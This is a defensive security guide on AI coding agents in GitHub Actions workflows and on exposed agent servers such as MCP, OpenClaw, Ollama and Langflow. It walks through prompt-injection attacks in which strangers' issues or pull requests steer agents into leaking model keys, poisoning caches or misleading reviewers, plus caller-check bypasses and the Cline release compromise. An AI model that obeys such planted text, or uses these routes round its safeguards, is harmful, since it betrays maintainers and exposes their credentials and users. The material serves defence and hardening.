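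RyotaK's article gives no CVE number for the bot bug. CVE-2026-47751 is a separate flaw, fixed earlier, in how the action loaded a pull request's MCP configuration. Someone who looks up that CVE and finds version 1.0.74 installed could wrongly conclude that the bot bug is fixed too.

Wiz found the same test of the account's name in both Anthropic's action and OpenAI's, but says attackers could exploit it only where a maintainer had chosen to allow bots. Wiz's and RyotaK's descriptions probably differ because RyotaK examined automation mode before it had the human check.

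Allowing bots by name can also let outsiders start an agent. Wiz points out that the allowlist compares only names. If a workflow lists a bot name that nobody has registered on GitHub, an attacker could register it. A genuine bot may also act on someone else's behalf. Wiz showed that an outsider could trigger Dependabot activity on a pull request, so that GitHub recorded Dependabot as the caller. Several popular projects had allowed Dependabot to start Anthropic's action.

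After Wiz's research, OpenAI introduced its named list and stopped trusting Dependabot automatically. Anthropic changed its documentation to explain that the action doesn't check the permissions of the bots a maintainer allows, but existing workflows that list Dependabot behave as before. It would be safer to check with GitHub whether an administrator had installed the app on that repository, and with what permissions.

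### The wildcard in the example workflow

The second problem, which RyotaK reported on 17 January, was the example workflow that many projects had copied. It set `allowed_non_write_users` to the wildcard, and the action applied that setting as designed. According to a comment beside the line, the wildcard was needed to sort issues created by people without write access.

Anthropic's *Security* page suggested reserving the option for workflows with "extremely limited permissions", such as labelling issues. RyotaK objects that even the access needed for labelling isn't very limited. GitHub has no separate permission for adding labels, so the agent gets permission to write to issues, which includes editing what other people wrote.

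The wildcard could also undermine a workflow that didn't use it. Many projects ran a sorting agent that anyone could start alongside a more powerful agent that only trusted people could start. RyotaK showed that a stranger could use the first agent to gain permission to edit issues, then change a trusted person's request to the second. A maintainer who reviewed the second workflow alone would have found a correct caller check. Anthropic's rule about edited text now blocks this route, but the case is a good reason to review all of a repository's agent workflows together.

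Attackers are known to have exploited only the misconfiguration, and RyotaK counts the Cline incident among those attacks. The Hacker News notes that he demonstrated the bot bug only in his own test repositories, so reports that describe all the issues as "exploited" are misleading.

Anthropic has since added a reminder to its own repository. *Add non-write users check workflow* (OctavianGuzu, 2026), merged on 24 February, describes an automatic comment that requests a security review whenever a pull request adds or changes `allowed_non_write_users`. Other projects could copy this with little effort, and the comment reaches maintainers while they are deciding who can start an agent.

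Automatic checkers can also find the setting, but they detect only the patterns they were written to detect. sisaku-security's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule* flags only the exact wildcard. It wouldn't flag a long list of named outsiders, or a scheduled job that reads strangers' issues. The rule's documentation also presents `org-members` as a safer value that admits only an organisation's members, but Anthropic documents no such value. The option takes usernames or the wildcard, so the action would presumably look for a user called "org-members". People who copy this advice can spread the mistake, just as they can by copying a faulty example workflow.

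### Reviewing one workflow

The hypothetical map-drawing library's volunteers now want an agent that investigates bug reports and prepares fixes on a separate branch. One of them builds a workflow for claude-code-action from examples found online. The table shows the review of that workflow and its correction.

| Setting | First version | Who or what it admits | Corrected version |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
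| Events | New issues, comments and `pull_request_target` | Any stranger | Only the labelling of an issue |
| Trigger | The phrase "@claude" | Anyone who types it | The label `agent-fix` |
| `allowed_non_write_users` | Wildcard | Every GitHub account | Removed |
| `allowed_bots` | Wildcard | Apps that the project never installed | Removed |
| Comments the agent receives | Everyone's | Text from any passer-by | Only those of named maintainers |
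| Code in the agent's folder | The pull request's version | Files chosen by the pull request's author | The project's own main branch |
| Version of the action | 1.0.70 | Callers and configuration that later fixes block | A current release, no older than 1.0.94 |

If the volunteers removed only the two wildcards, strangers could no longer start the agent, but the workflow would still load an outsider's code whenever a maintainer asked for help with a pull request. If they changed only the events, the wildcards would stay in the file and would take effect if someone later added comments back to the list of events.

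They should keep the line that supplies the GitHub token, even though they added it only because the wildcard required it. If they delete it, the action falls back on its more powerful default token, which could give the agent more access than it had before.

With the corrected version, a volunteer reads each new report and adds the label if the bug seems worth investigating. The action then checks that the volunteer has write access. If someone with only the triage role adds the label, the run fails, which may surprise a project that relies on triage volunteers. Issue templates should not add the label automatically, because strangers would then be applying it to reports that no volunteer had reviewed.

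Prompt injection remains possible because a stranger still writes the bug report. But an attacker now has to persuade a volunteer with that report to add the label, and can't try a hundred variations overnight.

### Rules for a whole organisation

A company with hundreds of repositories can't rely on someone reading every workflow file this closely. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced a public preview of rules that administrators can apply across many repositories to control which people, roles and apps may start workflows, and which events may start them. GitHub evaluates these rules before a run begins, so they apply even if a workflow file is misconfigured or an action doesn't check who triggered it.

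An organisation could, for instance, prohibit `pull_request_target` everywhere, or stop some contributors from starting workflows while still letting them change code. It is worth trying a rule in evaluation mode first, which shows what the rule would have blocked without blocking it, because a rule broad enough to stop strangers from starting an agent might also stop the ordinary tests on their pull requests.

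Like other caller checks, these rules can stop a stranger from triggering a run, but they can't detect whether a run triggered by a maintainer will expose the agent to a stranger's text.

### How open the agent needs to be

Maintainers have a good reason to let outsiders start an agent. Outsiders report many of the bugs on a public project, and an agent that responds only to maintainers can't sort those reports as they arrive. A quick response also helps the reporter, who may still remember details that a volunteer wouldn't ask for until a month later.

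Requiring a maintainer's label is a good alternative for some jobs but not others. Suppose the map project receives 40 issues a day and uses an agent to label them. A volunteer could do this in 30 seconds per issue, or 20 minutes in total, so if a volunteer has to read and approve each issue before the agent starts, the agent saves almost no time. But suppose the agent's job is to fix bugs, and three of those issues describe bugs that would each take two hours to fix. Adding a label to those three issues takes a few seconds and could save much of a day's work.

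Fixes and code reviews therefore suit runs that a maintainer starts. The router software project OpenWrt uses this design with Anthropic's action. Its *Claude Code Review* workflow begins a review when an owner, member or collaborator requests one in a comment on the pull request, and it can read the project's code but not change it. Outsiders can still get a review, but they have to wait for one of these people to request it.

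Sorting issues is a suitable task for a run that anyone can start but that has no write access. The *Gemini Issue Triage* workflow uses Google's action this way. An earlier step fetches the project's labels, and the step in which the model analyses the issue gets an empty GitHub token. The agent therefore has no GitHub credential for editing issues, even if a stranger's text causes it to try.

Removing an agent's write access doesn't always prevent harm. *GitLost*, Levi's report for Noma Security, describes an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows in which a public issue could make an agent reveal data from the same organisation's private repositories. The harm came from what the agent could read and where it could publish the result. An agent that anyone can start should be able to read only what the public can already see.

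Letting anyone start an agent can also increase a project's costs. OpenAI warns that strangers may file unrelated requests to get free work from the project's model. An empty GitHub token doesn't prevent this, because each run still uses the project's account with the model provider. A spending cap limits the bill, but strangers could use up the allowance and leave the project's real issues unsorted.

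RyotaK's advice not to let outsiders start an agent at all is little trouble to follow for jobs that change code, since a maintainer can start those runs. But it removes most of the benefit of using an agent to sort issues. A small project with few issues should probably accept that loss and label them by hand. A project with hundreds of issues a day has a stronger case for letting anyone start the agent, provided the agent can only suggest labels and has its own API key with a low spending limit.

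## Limiting what a workflow agent can reach

A caller check makes it harder for strangers to start an agent, but the agent may still read text they wrote. A maintainer should therefore assume that the agent is following hostile instructions and ask what it could then access.

A workflow is made up of jobs, and each job's steps share one runner. By default, everything in a job has the same level of trust, according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), so a manipulated agent can interfere with MCP servers, read credentials and contact any address. Shared trust suits ordinary scripts, which do only what someone wrote. GitHub's machines give each job a fresh runner, so a maintainer can often protect something by moving it to a job where no agent runs. Projects that supply their own runners must make sure that one run leaves nothing behind for the next.

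### The workflow's token

GitHub issues each job a temporary token for working with the repository. When someone opens a pull request from a fork, the ordinary `pull_request` event supplies a read-only token, while `pull_request_target` supplies one that can also write and gives the job access to the project's secrets. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* compares this access to the trust given to a collaborator's push. For most other events, a workflow that declares no permissions gets the default permissions its repository or organisation has chosen.

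GitHub considers `pull_request_target` safe as long as the workflow runs only the project's own code. That reasoning is weaker when the workflow includes an agent, because an outsider's text can steer the agent even if none of their code runs. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026) makes this point about agents that review pull requests automatically.

GitHub has since added a default policy that blocks `pull_request_target` in public repositories with no event policy. The policy started in evaluation mode, and GitHub set its enforcement date as 2 December 2026. Maintainers who need the event have to write a policy that allows it. Private repositories keep the old behaviour.

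Whatever event triggers the workflow, declaring only the permissions each job needs is the narrower choice. The map-drawing project's bug-fixing agent, for example, could run with a read-only token and save its proposed change as a file. A second job that doesn't use a model could then open a pull request with a write token. The volunteers would have to write the second job, and the agent couldn't post progress updates while it works.

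### Stored secrets and identity tokens

As of March 2026, secrets in GitHub Actions belonged to a whole repository or organisation rather than to one workflow. GitHub (2026) acknowledged in its security roadmap that this makes them hard to use safely, especially when one workflow calls another and passes it credentials. GitHub planned to let maintainers tie a secret to a branch, an environment or a particular workflow, so that a modified workflow wouldn't receive it.

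Maintainers can get part of this benefit by creating more keys. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and environment, with only the permissions it needs, and alerts for unusual use. Someone has to track and replace all those keys, but a thief who steals the issue-sorting key can't use it to publish a release.

Having no stored key is better still. GitHub's Copilot CLI can now run in a workflow with the built-in token, so maintainers no longer need to store a personal access token for it. For outside services, a workflow can use an identity token, a short-lived signed statement of which workflow is running. A cloud provider or package registry checks the statement and grants temporary access. The npm package registry calls this trusted publishing. GitHub describes removing long-lived credentials as the most effective thing a project can do against this kind of attack.

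By default, a job can't request an identity token. A workflow can give it permission, but the permission applies to the whole job. If an agent shares a job with the release step, hostile text could lead the agent to request a token and publish something, even though the project stores no publishing key. Maintainers should give the permission only to a release job without an agent, and configure the outside service to accept tokens only from that workflow. This takes some setup with each service.

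Since May 2026, npm has also offered optional staged publishing, which holds a new version until a person approves it with a second login factor. With this turned on, releases are no longer fully automatic, but a stolen workflow credential alone is not enough to publish a package.

### Credentials that checkout leaves behind

Most workflows begin with GitHub's checkout action, which copies the repository onto the runner. By default, the action also saves the job's token in a file so later steps can fetch or push code without logging in. Older versions put the file inside the project's folder, while version 6 uses a temporary folder elsewhere on the runner. An agent that can read files outside the project may find the token in either place.

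Setting `persist-credentials` to `false` stops the action from leaving the token on disk. A later step that pushes code then needs its own way to log in. Isbarov and colleagues recommend the change for every repository, whether or not it uses an agent.

They also recorded how vendors' own workflows handle this setting and which tools those workflows give the agent. The table shows the five GitHub workflows they tested and the event in the vendor's published version of each.

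| Workflow | Event | Does checkout leave the token on disk? | What the agent may run |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude, pull request review | `pull_request` | Yes | Named commands for reading and commenting on pull requests |
| Claude, issue sorting | `issues` | Yes | Anything |
| Codex, pull request review | `pull_request` | Yes | Whatever Codex's default sandbox allows |
| Gemini, general assistant | `pull_request` | No | Five shell commands that read or print text |
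| Cline, general assistant | `issue_comment` | Yes | Anything |

Both workflows with unrestricted tools also let any GitHub account start the agent. Someone who copied either one unchanged would have had the loosest option for both settings.

The checkout action can also bring a stranger's files onto the runner. Since June 2026, it has fetched a fork's code in a `pull_request_target` workflow only if the maintainer sets the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` option. GitHub (2026) notes that the change doesn't cover other events, such as `issue_comment`, or steps that fetch the code some other way.

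### Tools, and a gap between two of them

Tool access has no single default, as the table shows, so a maintainer has to check what each workflow grants. Restricting an agent to a short list of named tools is safer, but the agent then can't do jobs that need other tools. For example, a review agent without shell access can't run the project's tests.

Even a tool that only reads files could expose secrets, as Microsoft's June 2026 report on Claude Code's GitHub action describes. When a workflow admitted people without write access, the action automatically ran shell commands in a sandbox, with secrets removed from their environment. But the file-reading tool ran inside the main program, which still held those secrets. In a lab test, Microsoft's researchers used hostile text to make the agent read and reveal the model provider's key.

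GitHub hides credentials it recognises in logs and comments, but it missed this key because the model had altered it before printing it. Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128 by blocking the tool from certain system files. This closes the route Microsoft found, but it protects only the sensitive files Anthropic thought to block.

The gap was hard to see from outside. Microsoft's researchers first had an AI model test the action for an hour without its source code, and it found nothing useful. They found the gap after giving the model the code and guiding its search. Maintainers can't be expected to repeat that work, but they can check whether each tool, including web access and MCP servers, runs inside the sandbox. If this isn't documented, it is safer to assume that the tool can read anything available to the job.

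### Network access

As of March 2026, GitHub's runners allowed unrestricted outbound connections, so an agent that obtained a key could send it anywhere. GitHub is building a firewall outside the runner's virtual machine, so an attacker with full control of the runner couldn't switch it off. By mid-2026, a technical preview of the firewall logged outgoing traffic but did not yet block any.

The narrower choice is a list of permitted sites, which some agent tools and workflow systems already provide. The list has to be maintained, since a build can fail whenever a package moves to a new address. GitHub suggests recording a workflow's normal traffic first and writing the list from that, which should avoid many of these failures.

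A list of allowed network destinations can't prevent every leak, because every workflow has to reach GitHub, and an agent that may post public comments there can put a secret in one. Network limits therefore work only alongside limits on what the agent may write.

### Caches shared with release jobs

A cache keeps downloaded packages and other files between runs so that later runs finish faster. GitHub's *cache action usage* warns that GitHub doesn't sign or verify the contents, and that a workflow may execute restored files. An issue-sorting workflow with no publishing rights could therefore cache a file that a release workflow later runs with all its credentials.

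Until June 2026, a GitHub Actions workflow could write to the cache regardless of which event triggered it. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes the new default. If people without write access to the repository can trigger the event, the workflow can restore files from the default branch's cache but can't save any there. Workflows that can still save include those started by a push, on a schedule or manually.

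The change slows some workflows that used to fill the cache themselves. When one of them tries to save to the cache, GitHub logs a warning and the job continues. Maintainers can restore the speed by having a trusted workflow, such as one that runs on each push, keep the cache up to date.

A nightly agent that reads the day's new issues can still write to the shared cache because it runs on a schedule, even though strangers wrote its input. Maintainers can restrict such a job with `cache-mode`, a setting GitHub introduced in September 2026 to control cache access for each workflow or job. The same setting can restore write access to an untrusted workflow, so reviewers should look for it.

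Maintainers can also protect release jobs by not restoring shared caches in them. *Disable automatic caching for sensitive events* (Stillhammer, 2026) describes a setup action that stopped using caches automatically for releases, pushes of version tags and two events that outsiders can influence. Maintainers can still turn caching on explicitly. Releases take longer without caching, but most projects publish far less often than they run tests.

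### Output that later steps use

Unless someone adds code to check it, the agent's output goes straight to the next step, which may have more access than the agent did. GitHub says to treat files that one workflow uploads for another as untrusted data, and an agent's output calls for the same caution.

A strict check accepts only a few expected values, such as the map project's seven labels. This is easy for labels but doesn't work for code or prose. A person can check code instead. Since June 2026, a pull request that GitHub's workflow bot creates can run the project's tests once a user approves. The tests will run code that the agent wrote, so the approval is a safeguard only if that user reads the change first.

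### Testing the changes together

Isbarov and colleagues tested several of these settings in live workflows. They ran five ordinary review tasks and nine attacks delivered through pull requests, five times each. The attacks were designed to steal credentials, mislead the reviewer or run up the model bill.

| Change to the workflow | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Review tasks completed, of 5 |
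| :- | -: | -: |
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Checkout doesn't leave the token on disk | 6 | 5 |
| Fewer tools | 5 | 4 |
| Markdown files removed before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| All three changes above | 2 | 4 |
| All three, and only listed authors can start a review | 0 | 3 |
| The agent can advise but can't merge | 9 | 4 |

Removing Markdown files helps because an outsider's pull request can add one, such as `CLAUDE.md`, that agents treat as the project's own instructions. But removing them hides legitimate documentation changes and would miss instructions in other formats.

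Only the change to the checkout step had no downside. Preventing the agent from merging did not stop any attack from reaching its original goal, because a misled reviewer can still tell a maintainer that faulty code is fine. Every attack in the set came from someone outside the list, so the row with no successful attacks is less impressive than it looks.

Nine attacks are too few to estimate how often real ones would succeed, and the results also depend on the model. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted the attacks that used instruction files, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The comparison is more useful for showing which kinds of harm each setting does not prevent.

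### Headless mode and the missing trust prompt

In headless mode nobody can answer the workspace trust prompt, so the vendor must make the tool trust the folder automatically, ignore the project's settings, or require the maintainer to declare trust in the workflow beforehand. Automatic trust keeps workflows running without extra configuration, but the folder may contain a stranger's pull request, which is the kind of project the prompt exists for.

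Until April 2026, Google's Gemini CLI automatically trusted folders in headless mode. Google announced this change and one other in an advisory published on 24 April and rated 10 out of 10 for severity. The public vulnerability database OSV reproduces the advisory as *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026).

| Behaviour | Before | After | What could break |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Folder trust in headless mode | Gemini CLI trusted the folder and loaded its settings and environment variables | The maintainer must declare trust before Gemini CLI loads them | Workflows that depend on the project's settings run without them |
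| Tool allowlist in YOLO mode | Gemini CLI ignored detailed limits, so permission for one shell command allowed any | Gemini CLI applies the allowlist | Workflows that used commands missing from the list may fail silently |

Under the old trust rule, an outsider could put environment variables in a pull request and get their own code to run when Gemini CLI loaded them. The allowlist problem required a prompt injection, but it affected maintainers who had followed Google's advice to set a strict allowlist for workflows that sort strangers' issues. The list's detailed limits had no effect in YOLO mode. Google credits Elad Meged of Novee Security and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security with reporting the issue, and its advisory mentions no real attack.

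The fixes are in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and 0.40.0-preview.3, and in version 0.1.22 of the run-gemini-cli action. By default, the action downloads the latest Gemini CLI, so most workflows automatically received the fixes and any breakage they caused. Workflows that name an older version stay exposed until a maintainer changes it. Naming an exact version, known as pinning, prevents a dependency from changing unnoticed but also delays security fixes.

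A maintainer whose workflow breaks can quickly fix it by setting the variable that declares the folder trusted. Some will probably do this without first tightening the workflow as Google advises, just as administrators often fix access errors by granting too much access. If the folder stays untrusted, however, Gemini CLI presumably ignores all of the project's own settings, including any that restrict the agent, so restrictions belong in the workflow or in the runner's user settings.

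### How several settings combined at Cline

The unauthorized Cline release in February 2026 depended on several of these settings at once. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that any GitHub user could start Cline's issue-sorting agent by opening an issue, and that it could run commands and write and edit files. Isbarov and colleagues, citing Cline's own account, describe an attack chain that continued with cache poisoning and credential theft. One of the stolen credentials was a long-lived token that could publish to npm.

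The unauthorised release of Cline's command-line tool, version 2.3.0, differed from the previous release in one file. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), the altered file made npm install OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program, alongside Cline. The version stayed up from 3:26 to 11:30 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. Cline's extensions for code editors were not affected. Whoever held the token could have published something far more harmful.

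Several changes would have interrupted the chain, at very different costs.

| Condition | Change | Cost to Cline |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Anyone could start the agent | Admit only people with write access | No automatic sorting of outsiders' issues |
| The agent could run commands and edit files | Let it only read the issue and propose a label | The agent can't investigate the code |
| The sorting workflow could write to a cache that the release process used | Make the cache read-only for sorting | Sorting may run slightly slower |
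| A stored token could publish at any time | Use identity tokens for publishing | Some setting up |

If the published accounts are right, making the cache read-only was the least disruptive single change that would have broken the attack chain. Sorting issues doesn't require saving files for a release, so Cline would have lost almost nothing. GitHub made this setting the default four months later. The agent could still have leaked any keys in its own job, which is a reason to restrict its tools as well.

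Identity tokens would have helped in a different way, by preventing an attacker whose code ran inside the release job from keeping a credential for later. The attacker might still have published something at that moment. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* includes a timeline in which the researcher Adnan Khan published the weakness on 9 February, and Cline's maintainers fixed it about half an hour later and deleted the workflows the same day. The unauthorised release came eight days after that, so the stolen token must still have worked, which suggests that the lasting credential mattered. Deleting a dangerous workflow doesn't cancel credentials it may already have leaked. Cline has since revoked the token and now publishes with identity tokens.

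### Designs that start from read-only access

A maintainer can tighten an ordinary action one setting at a time, or use a system that starts with almost no access and adds what the task needs. GitHub Agentic Workflows, in public preview since June 2026, takes the second approach. GitHub designed it assuming that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't.

The agent runs in its own container, with read-only access to GitHub and a firewall that permits only listed sites. A second container holds the model provider's key and forwards the agent's requests to the model, and a third holds the credentials for MCP servers. The agent can only propose changes to GitHub. After it stops, other software checks them against limits that the maintainer set in advance, such as a maximum of three pull requests per run. That software also removes secrets and unwanted links. A separate job with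 its own permissions then applies the changes that pass.

A maintainer can build a simpler version of GitHub's design by hand. One example is the Gemini workflow that gives its model an empty GitHub token, which removes the most obvious danger. The remaining risk depends on how much of the design the maintainer reproduces.

| What hostile text might achieve | Ordinary action with a read-only token | GitHub Agentic Workflows by default |
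| :- | :- | :- |
| Change code or issues directly | Prevented, if the job has no other write credential | Prevented |
| Steal the model provider's key | Possible if a tool can read it | Much harder, because the key is outside the agent's container |
| Send data to an unlisted site | Possible on a standard runner | Blocked by the firewall |
| Flood the project with comments or pull requests | Depends on the step that handles the output | Limited by type and number |
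| Produce a misleading review or a wrong label | Possible | Possible |
| Publish private material that the agent may read | Possible if its output is public | Possible if its output is public |

The last two rows describe the main limits of any read-only design. Isbarov and colleagues' results show that an agent doesn't need write access to mislead a maintainer. Levi reported an attack on private repositories that used access the agent was supposed to have. Neither a firewall nor a check on the number of comments can detect private information in a well-formed comment. In March 2026, GitHub said it planned further controls based on whether data is public or private and on who wrote it.

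The strict design also has drawbacks. GitHub notes that checking the output adds one job to each run, and GitHub's *Security Best Practices* shows that pull requests from forks don't start these workflows unless a maintainer allows them. A project that wants automatic reviews of outsiders' code must therefore loosen a default from the start, though it can allow particular forks, which is much narrower than allowing all of them.

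Coding agents also need compilers and other tools from the runner, so GitHub gives the agent read-only access to most of the runner's files and hides selected folders behind empty ones. A secret in a folder that isn't hidden would presumably remain readable. Maintainers can also add their own steps and connections to other services, which GitHub says need a separate review because the default protections may not cover them. For example, a step that writes a cloud key to disk before the agent starts could let the agent read that key, despite the measures that keep secrets out of its container.

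## Setting up agent servers and frameworks

A workflow runner usually lasts for one job, and strangers can't normally connect to it. Many other agent programs are servers, which keep running and wait for requests. These include some MCP servers, the control panels of self-hosted agents, and programs such as Ollama, which runs language models on the user's own hardware. People often set up such a server for their own use on one machine. Whether anyone else can use it depends mainly on which network addresses it listens on and whether it requires a login.

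### Local and public addresses

A server that listens on 127.0.0.1, also called localhost, accepts connections only from programs on the same computer. A server that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections through every network interface the computer has, including Wi-Fi, so other devices on a home network can connect to it. If it runs on a cloud server with a public address and no firewall, anyone on the internet can connect.

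An MCP server can communicate with an agent tool without using a network. In this arrangement, called stdio, the tool starts the server and exchanges messages with it directly, so other machines can't reach it, as Padilla explains in *Exposed by Design* (2026). Servers that use HTTP need a network address. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, notes that the protocol doesn't require these servers to authenticate callers.

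Each container has its own localhost, and a program that listens only there can't receive connections from the host, the computer running the container. Container images therefore usually set programs to listen on every interface. This exposes little until the user publishes the port, which connects it to a port on the host. Docker publishes to all of the host's interfaces unless the user specifies an address.

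Ollama's default network settings are safer when it is installed directly than when it runs from the official container image. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a direct installation listens only on 127.0.0.1. The container image listens on every interface, and the standard instructions publish its port without specifying an address. Neither version has built-in authentication. Tutorials also tell people to open the direct installation to the network so they can use it from another device.

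| Setup | Who can connect |
| :- | :- |
| Server on 127.0.0.1 | Programs on the same computer, including its web browser |
| Server on 0.0.0.0 | Any device that can reach the computer |
| Container on 0.0.0.0, port not published | The host and, usually, other containers on the same container network |
| Container port published to 127.0.0.1 | Programs on the host |
| Container port published without an address | Any device that can reach the host |

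### How a web page can reach a local service

A server that listens only on localhost is still reachable from the user's own browser, which runs code from every site the user visits. A web page can often send a request to a local address even though the browser won't let it read the reply. The request alone can cause harm if it triggers an action.

MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers, listened on every interface and required no authentication by default, according to an alert from ADGM (2025), Abu Dhabi's international financial centre. It could also start programs on the developer's computer. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) described how a malicious website could use Inspector to run code when a developer visited the site. The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

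Since version 0.14.1, Inspector by default listens only on 127.0.0.1, requires a random token created at startup, and checks which site a request came from, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-49596*. Restricting the address alone would have kept out other devices but not web pages in the developer's browser.

The token doesn't protect Inspector from someone who can open its web page over the network, because Inspector inserts the token into the page each time it loads, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. Other websites normally can't read that page. In its documentation for Inspector's container image, the project therefore tells users to publish the container's ports only to 127.0.0.1, which blocks connections from other machines.

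The official libraries for writing MCP servers had a related gap that exposed servers to an attack called DNS rebinding. The attacker changes the address behind their own domain name so that it points to the visitor's computer. The browser still treats the attacker's page and the local service as one site, so the page can read the service's replies. A server can prevent this by refusing any request whose site name it doesn't recognise.

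The TypeScript library left this protection off by default before version 1.24.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2 December 2025). Docker's *CVE-2025-66414* describes the problem as affecting only local HTTP servers without authentication, where an attacker could call the server's tools as if they were the user. Servers that use stdio were not affected. The Python library had the same default until version 1.23.0.

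Both libraries now turn the protection on for local servers built with their standard helper functions, but developers who assemble the web server themselves still have to add it. The fix reaches users only after each MCP server's developer updates the library and releases a new version, so a user with a fully updated agent tool may still run an exposed server.

### OpenClaw's gateways and Langflow's automatic login

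OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their email, messages and other accounts. Its gateway, which accepts connections, has a web control panel. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default and its documentation recommends an encrypted SSH tunnel for remote access. Censys nevertheless found 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January 2026.

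A security researcher found hundreds of exposed control panels. MITRE (2026) classifies the case as leading to credential access and command execution. The panels store keys for several AI services, according to *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026).

One cause was that OpenClaw trusted connections from its own machine. People who want to reach a service remotely often install a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside requests and passes them on. If the proxy ran on the same machine and the user hadn't configured OpenClaw for it, a stranger's request could appear to be local. At the end of January, OpenClaw began requiring a token or password for its gateway, which gives some protection even if the user misconfigures the address or proxy.

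The SANS Internet Storm Center described a decoy server that recorded 52 requests from outsiders searching for OpenClaw and other AI software between 10 March and 13 April 2026. The count doesn't measure how often anyone got in.

Langflow, a tool for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen, has an automatic login setting that, as of 2025, was on by default and logged every visitor in as an administrator. This is convenient for one person on a laptop, but on a public server it lets a stranger change the agents and add code for the server to run. Version 1.5 began requiring a key for most requests from other programs but kept automatic login on for people using the web page.

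Langflow's exposure on the public internet grew by 169% in nine months, according to a preview of Censys's 2026 internet report. Langflow also had 18 vulnerabilities published between 2024 and 2026, four of which are in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Several let a caller run code without logging in. Operators therefore have to install updates as well as turn off automatic login, and should keep the server off the public internet even if they do both.

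### The latest internet scans

Censys' October 2026 report covers 44 AI-related products. According to *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026), the number of addresses exposing them rose from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. OpenClaw grew fastest early in the year, from two exposed panels on 11 January to 85,478 on 7 April. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) cites more than 54,000 from the same report, probably for July.

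Academic and independent researchers have also counted MCP servers. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected candidate servers from two search engines for internet-connected devices, then contacted each server. Padilla gathered candidates from eleven sources, including code-hosting sites and MCP directories. An analysis on longform.social compared two scanning services' results for Ollama.

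| Software | Date | How the scan identified it | Count |
| :- | :- | :- | -: |
| MCP servers | 28 April 2026 | Censys completed the protocol's opening exchange and listed the tools | 12,520 services on 8,758 addresses |
| MCP servers | Published May 2026 | Zhou and colleagues checked search-engine results with the same opening exchange | 7,973 |
| MCP servers | July 2026 | Padilla checked candidates from eleven sources over four runs | 640 |
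| OpenClaw | 31 January 2026 | Censys matched the titles of web pages | 21,639 |
| OpenClaw | 7 April 2026 | Censys counted exposed control panels | 85,478 |
| Ollama | 13 February 2026 | Xu and colleagues scanned its standard port and checked the reply | 16,059 addresses |
| Ollama | 11 May 2026 | longform.social compared two scanning services | 25,000–30,000 |

### What a reachable address may contain

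Zhou and colleagues started with 28,715 addresses that looked like MCP servers, but only 7,973 responded correctly. Of those, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any authentication.

Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one belonged to a company that had meant to keep it internal, and anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

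Censys classified 687 of the MCP services it found as able to control a computer, and about 90 had tools with names such as "run command". Censys didn't try to run the tools, so some may not work. Another 1,141 services offered no tools or data at all. One server advertised production databases and API keys, but Censys concluded that it was probably a decoy because none of the configuration data looked legitimate.

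Padilla found that 91.8% of the servers he tested lacked OAuth, a standard way to grant limited access to an account. Some of those servers may still have restricted access, because a server can require a password or key instead. In Zhou and colleagues' larger sample, 29% used a fixed token or key. OAuth doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in every one.

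### Why scans disagree

The period covered can change a count by a factor of nearly ten. Xu and colleagues found 16,059 Ollama addresses on the last day of their study but 152,137 over the whole year. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys, reached its widely quoted figure of about 175,000 by adding up the hosts it saw over 293 days. Neither large figure measures how many were open at once. Counting addresses can also overstate the number of machines, since a provider can give one server several addresses over a year, and about a quarter of the Ollama addresses appeared on only one day.

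Scans also find different parts of the same population. In Censys' MCP data, 38.5% of services responded only to requests that used the right hostname, so a scan of bare addresses would miss them. One address hosted 177 services, so the number of services is a poor guide to the number of operators. A scan that matches page titles will miss a control panel that someone has renamed. Scan results can also go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's third run, 41.6% were gone three days later. He attributes this to hasty deployment, although many could have been short tests that ended as planned.

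Censys counted about 294,000 exposed addresses across 43 AI products in its preview, but about 268,000 across 44 in its final report. Both versions showed growth of just over 60% in nine months. A trend measured by one method is therefore more reliable than a comparison between totals from different scans. For an organisation, a list of its own servers is more useful than either.

Xu and colleagues think better defaults and alerts from hosting companies would be more effective than contacting operators one by one, and their data support this. Across five vulnerabilities, at most 2.9% of the addresses running an affected version had upgraded in place by the end of the study. Most improvement came from old servers disappearing and newer ones appearing. As with the open databases, a warning to current operators would not reach people who set up servers later.

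### Framework options that run code or load unsafe data

Frameworks need a different kind of review, because an agent built with one can run hostile code without accepting any network connections. Python's pickle format is a common cause. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding saved objects, so loading an untrusted file may run malicious code.

LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, once loaded some saved search indexes in Python's pickle format by default. Since early 2024, developers have had to set `allow_dangerous_deserialization` first. LangChain later added `allow_dangerous_code` for agents that analyse tables by writing and running Python, and these agents won't start unless developers set it.

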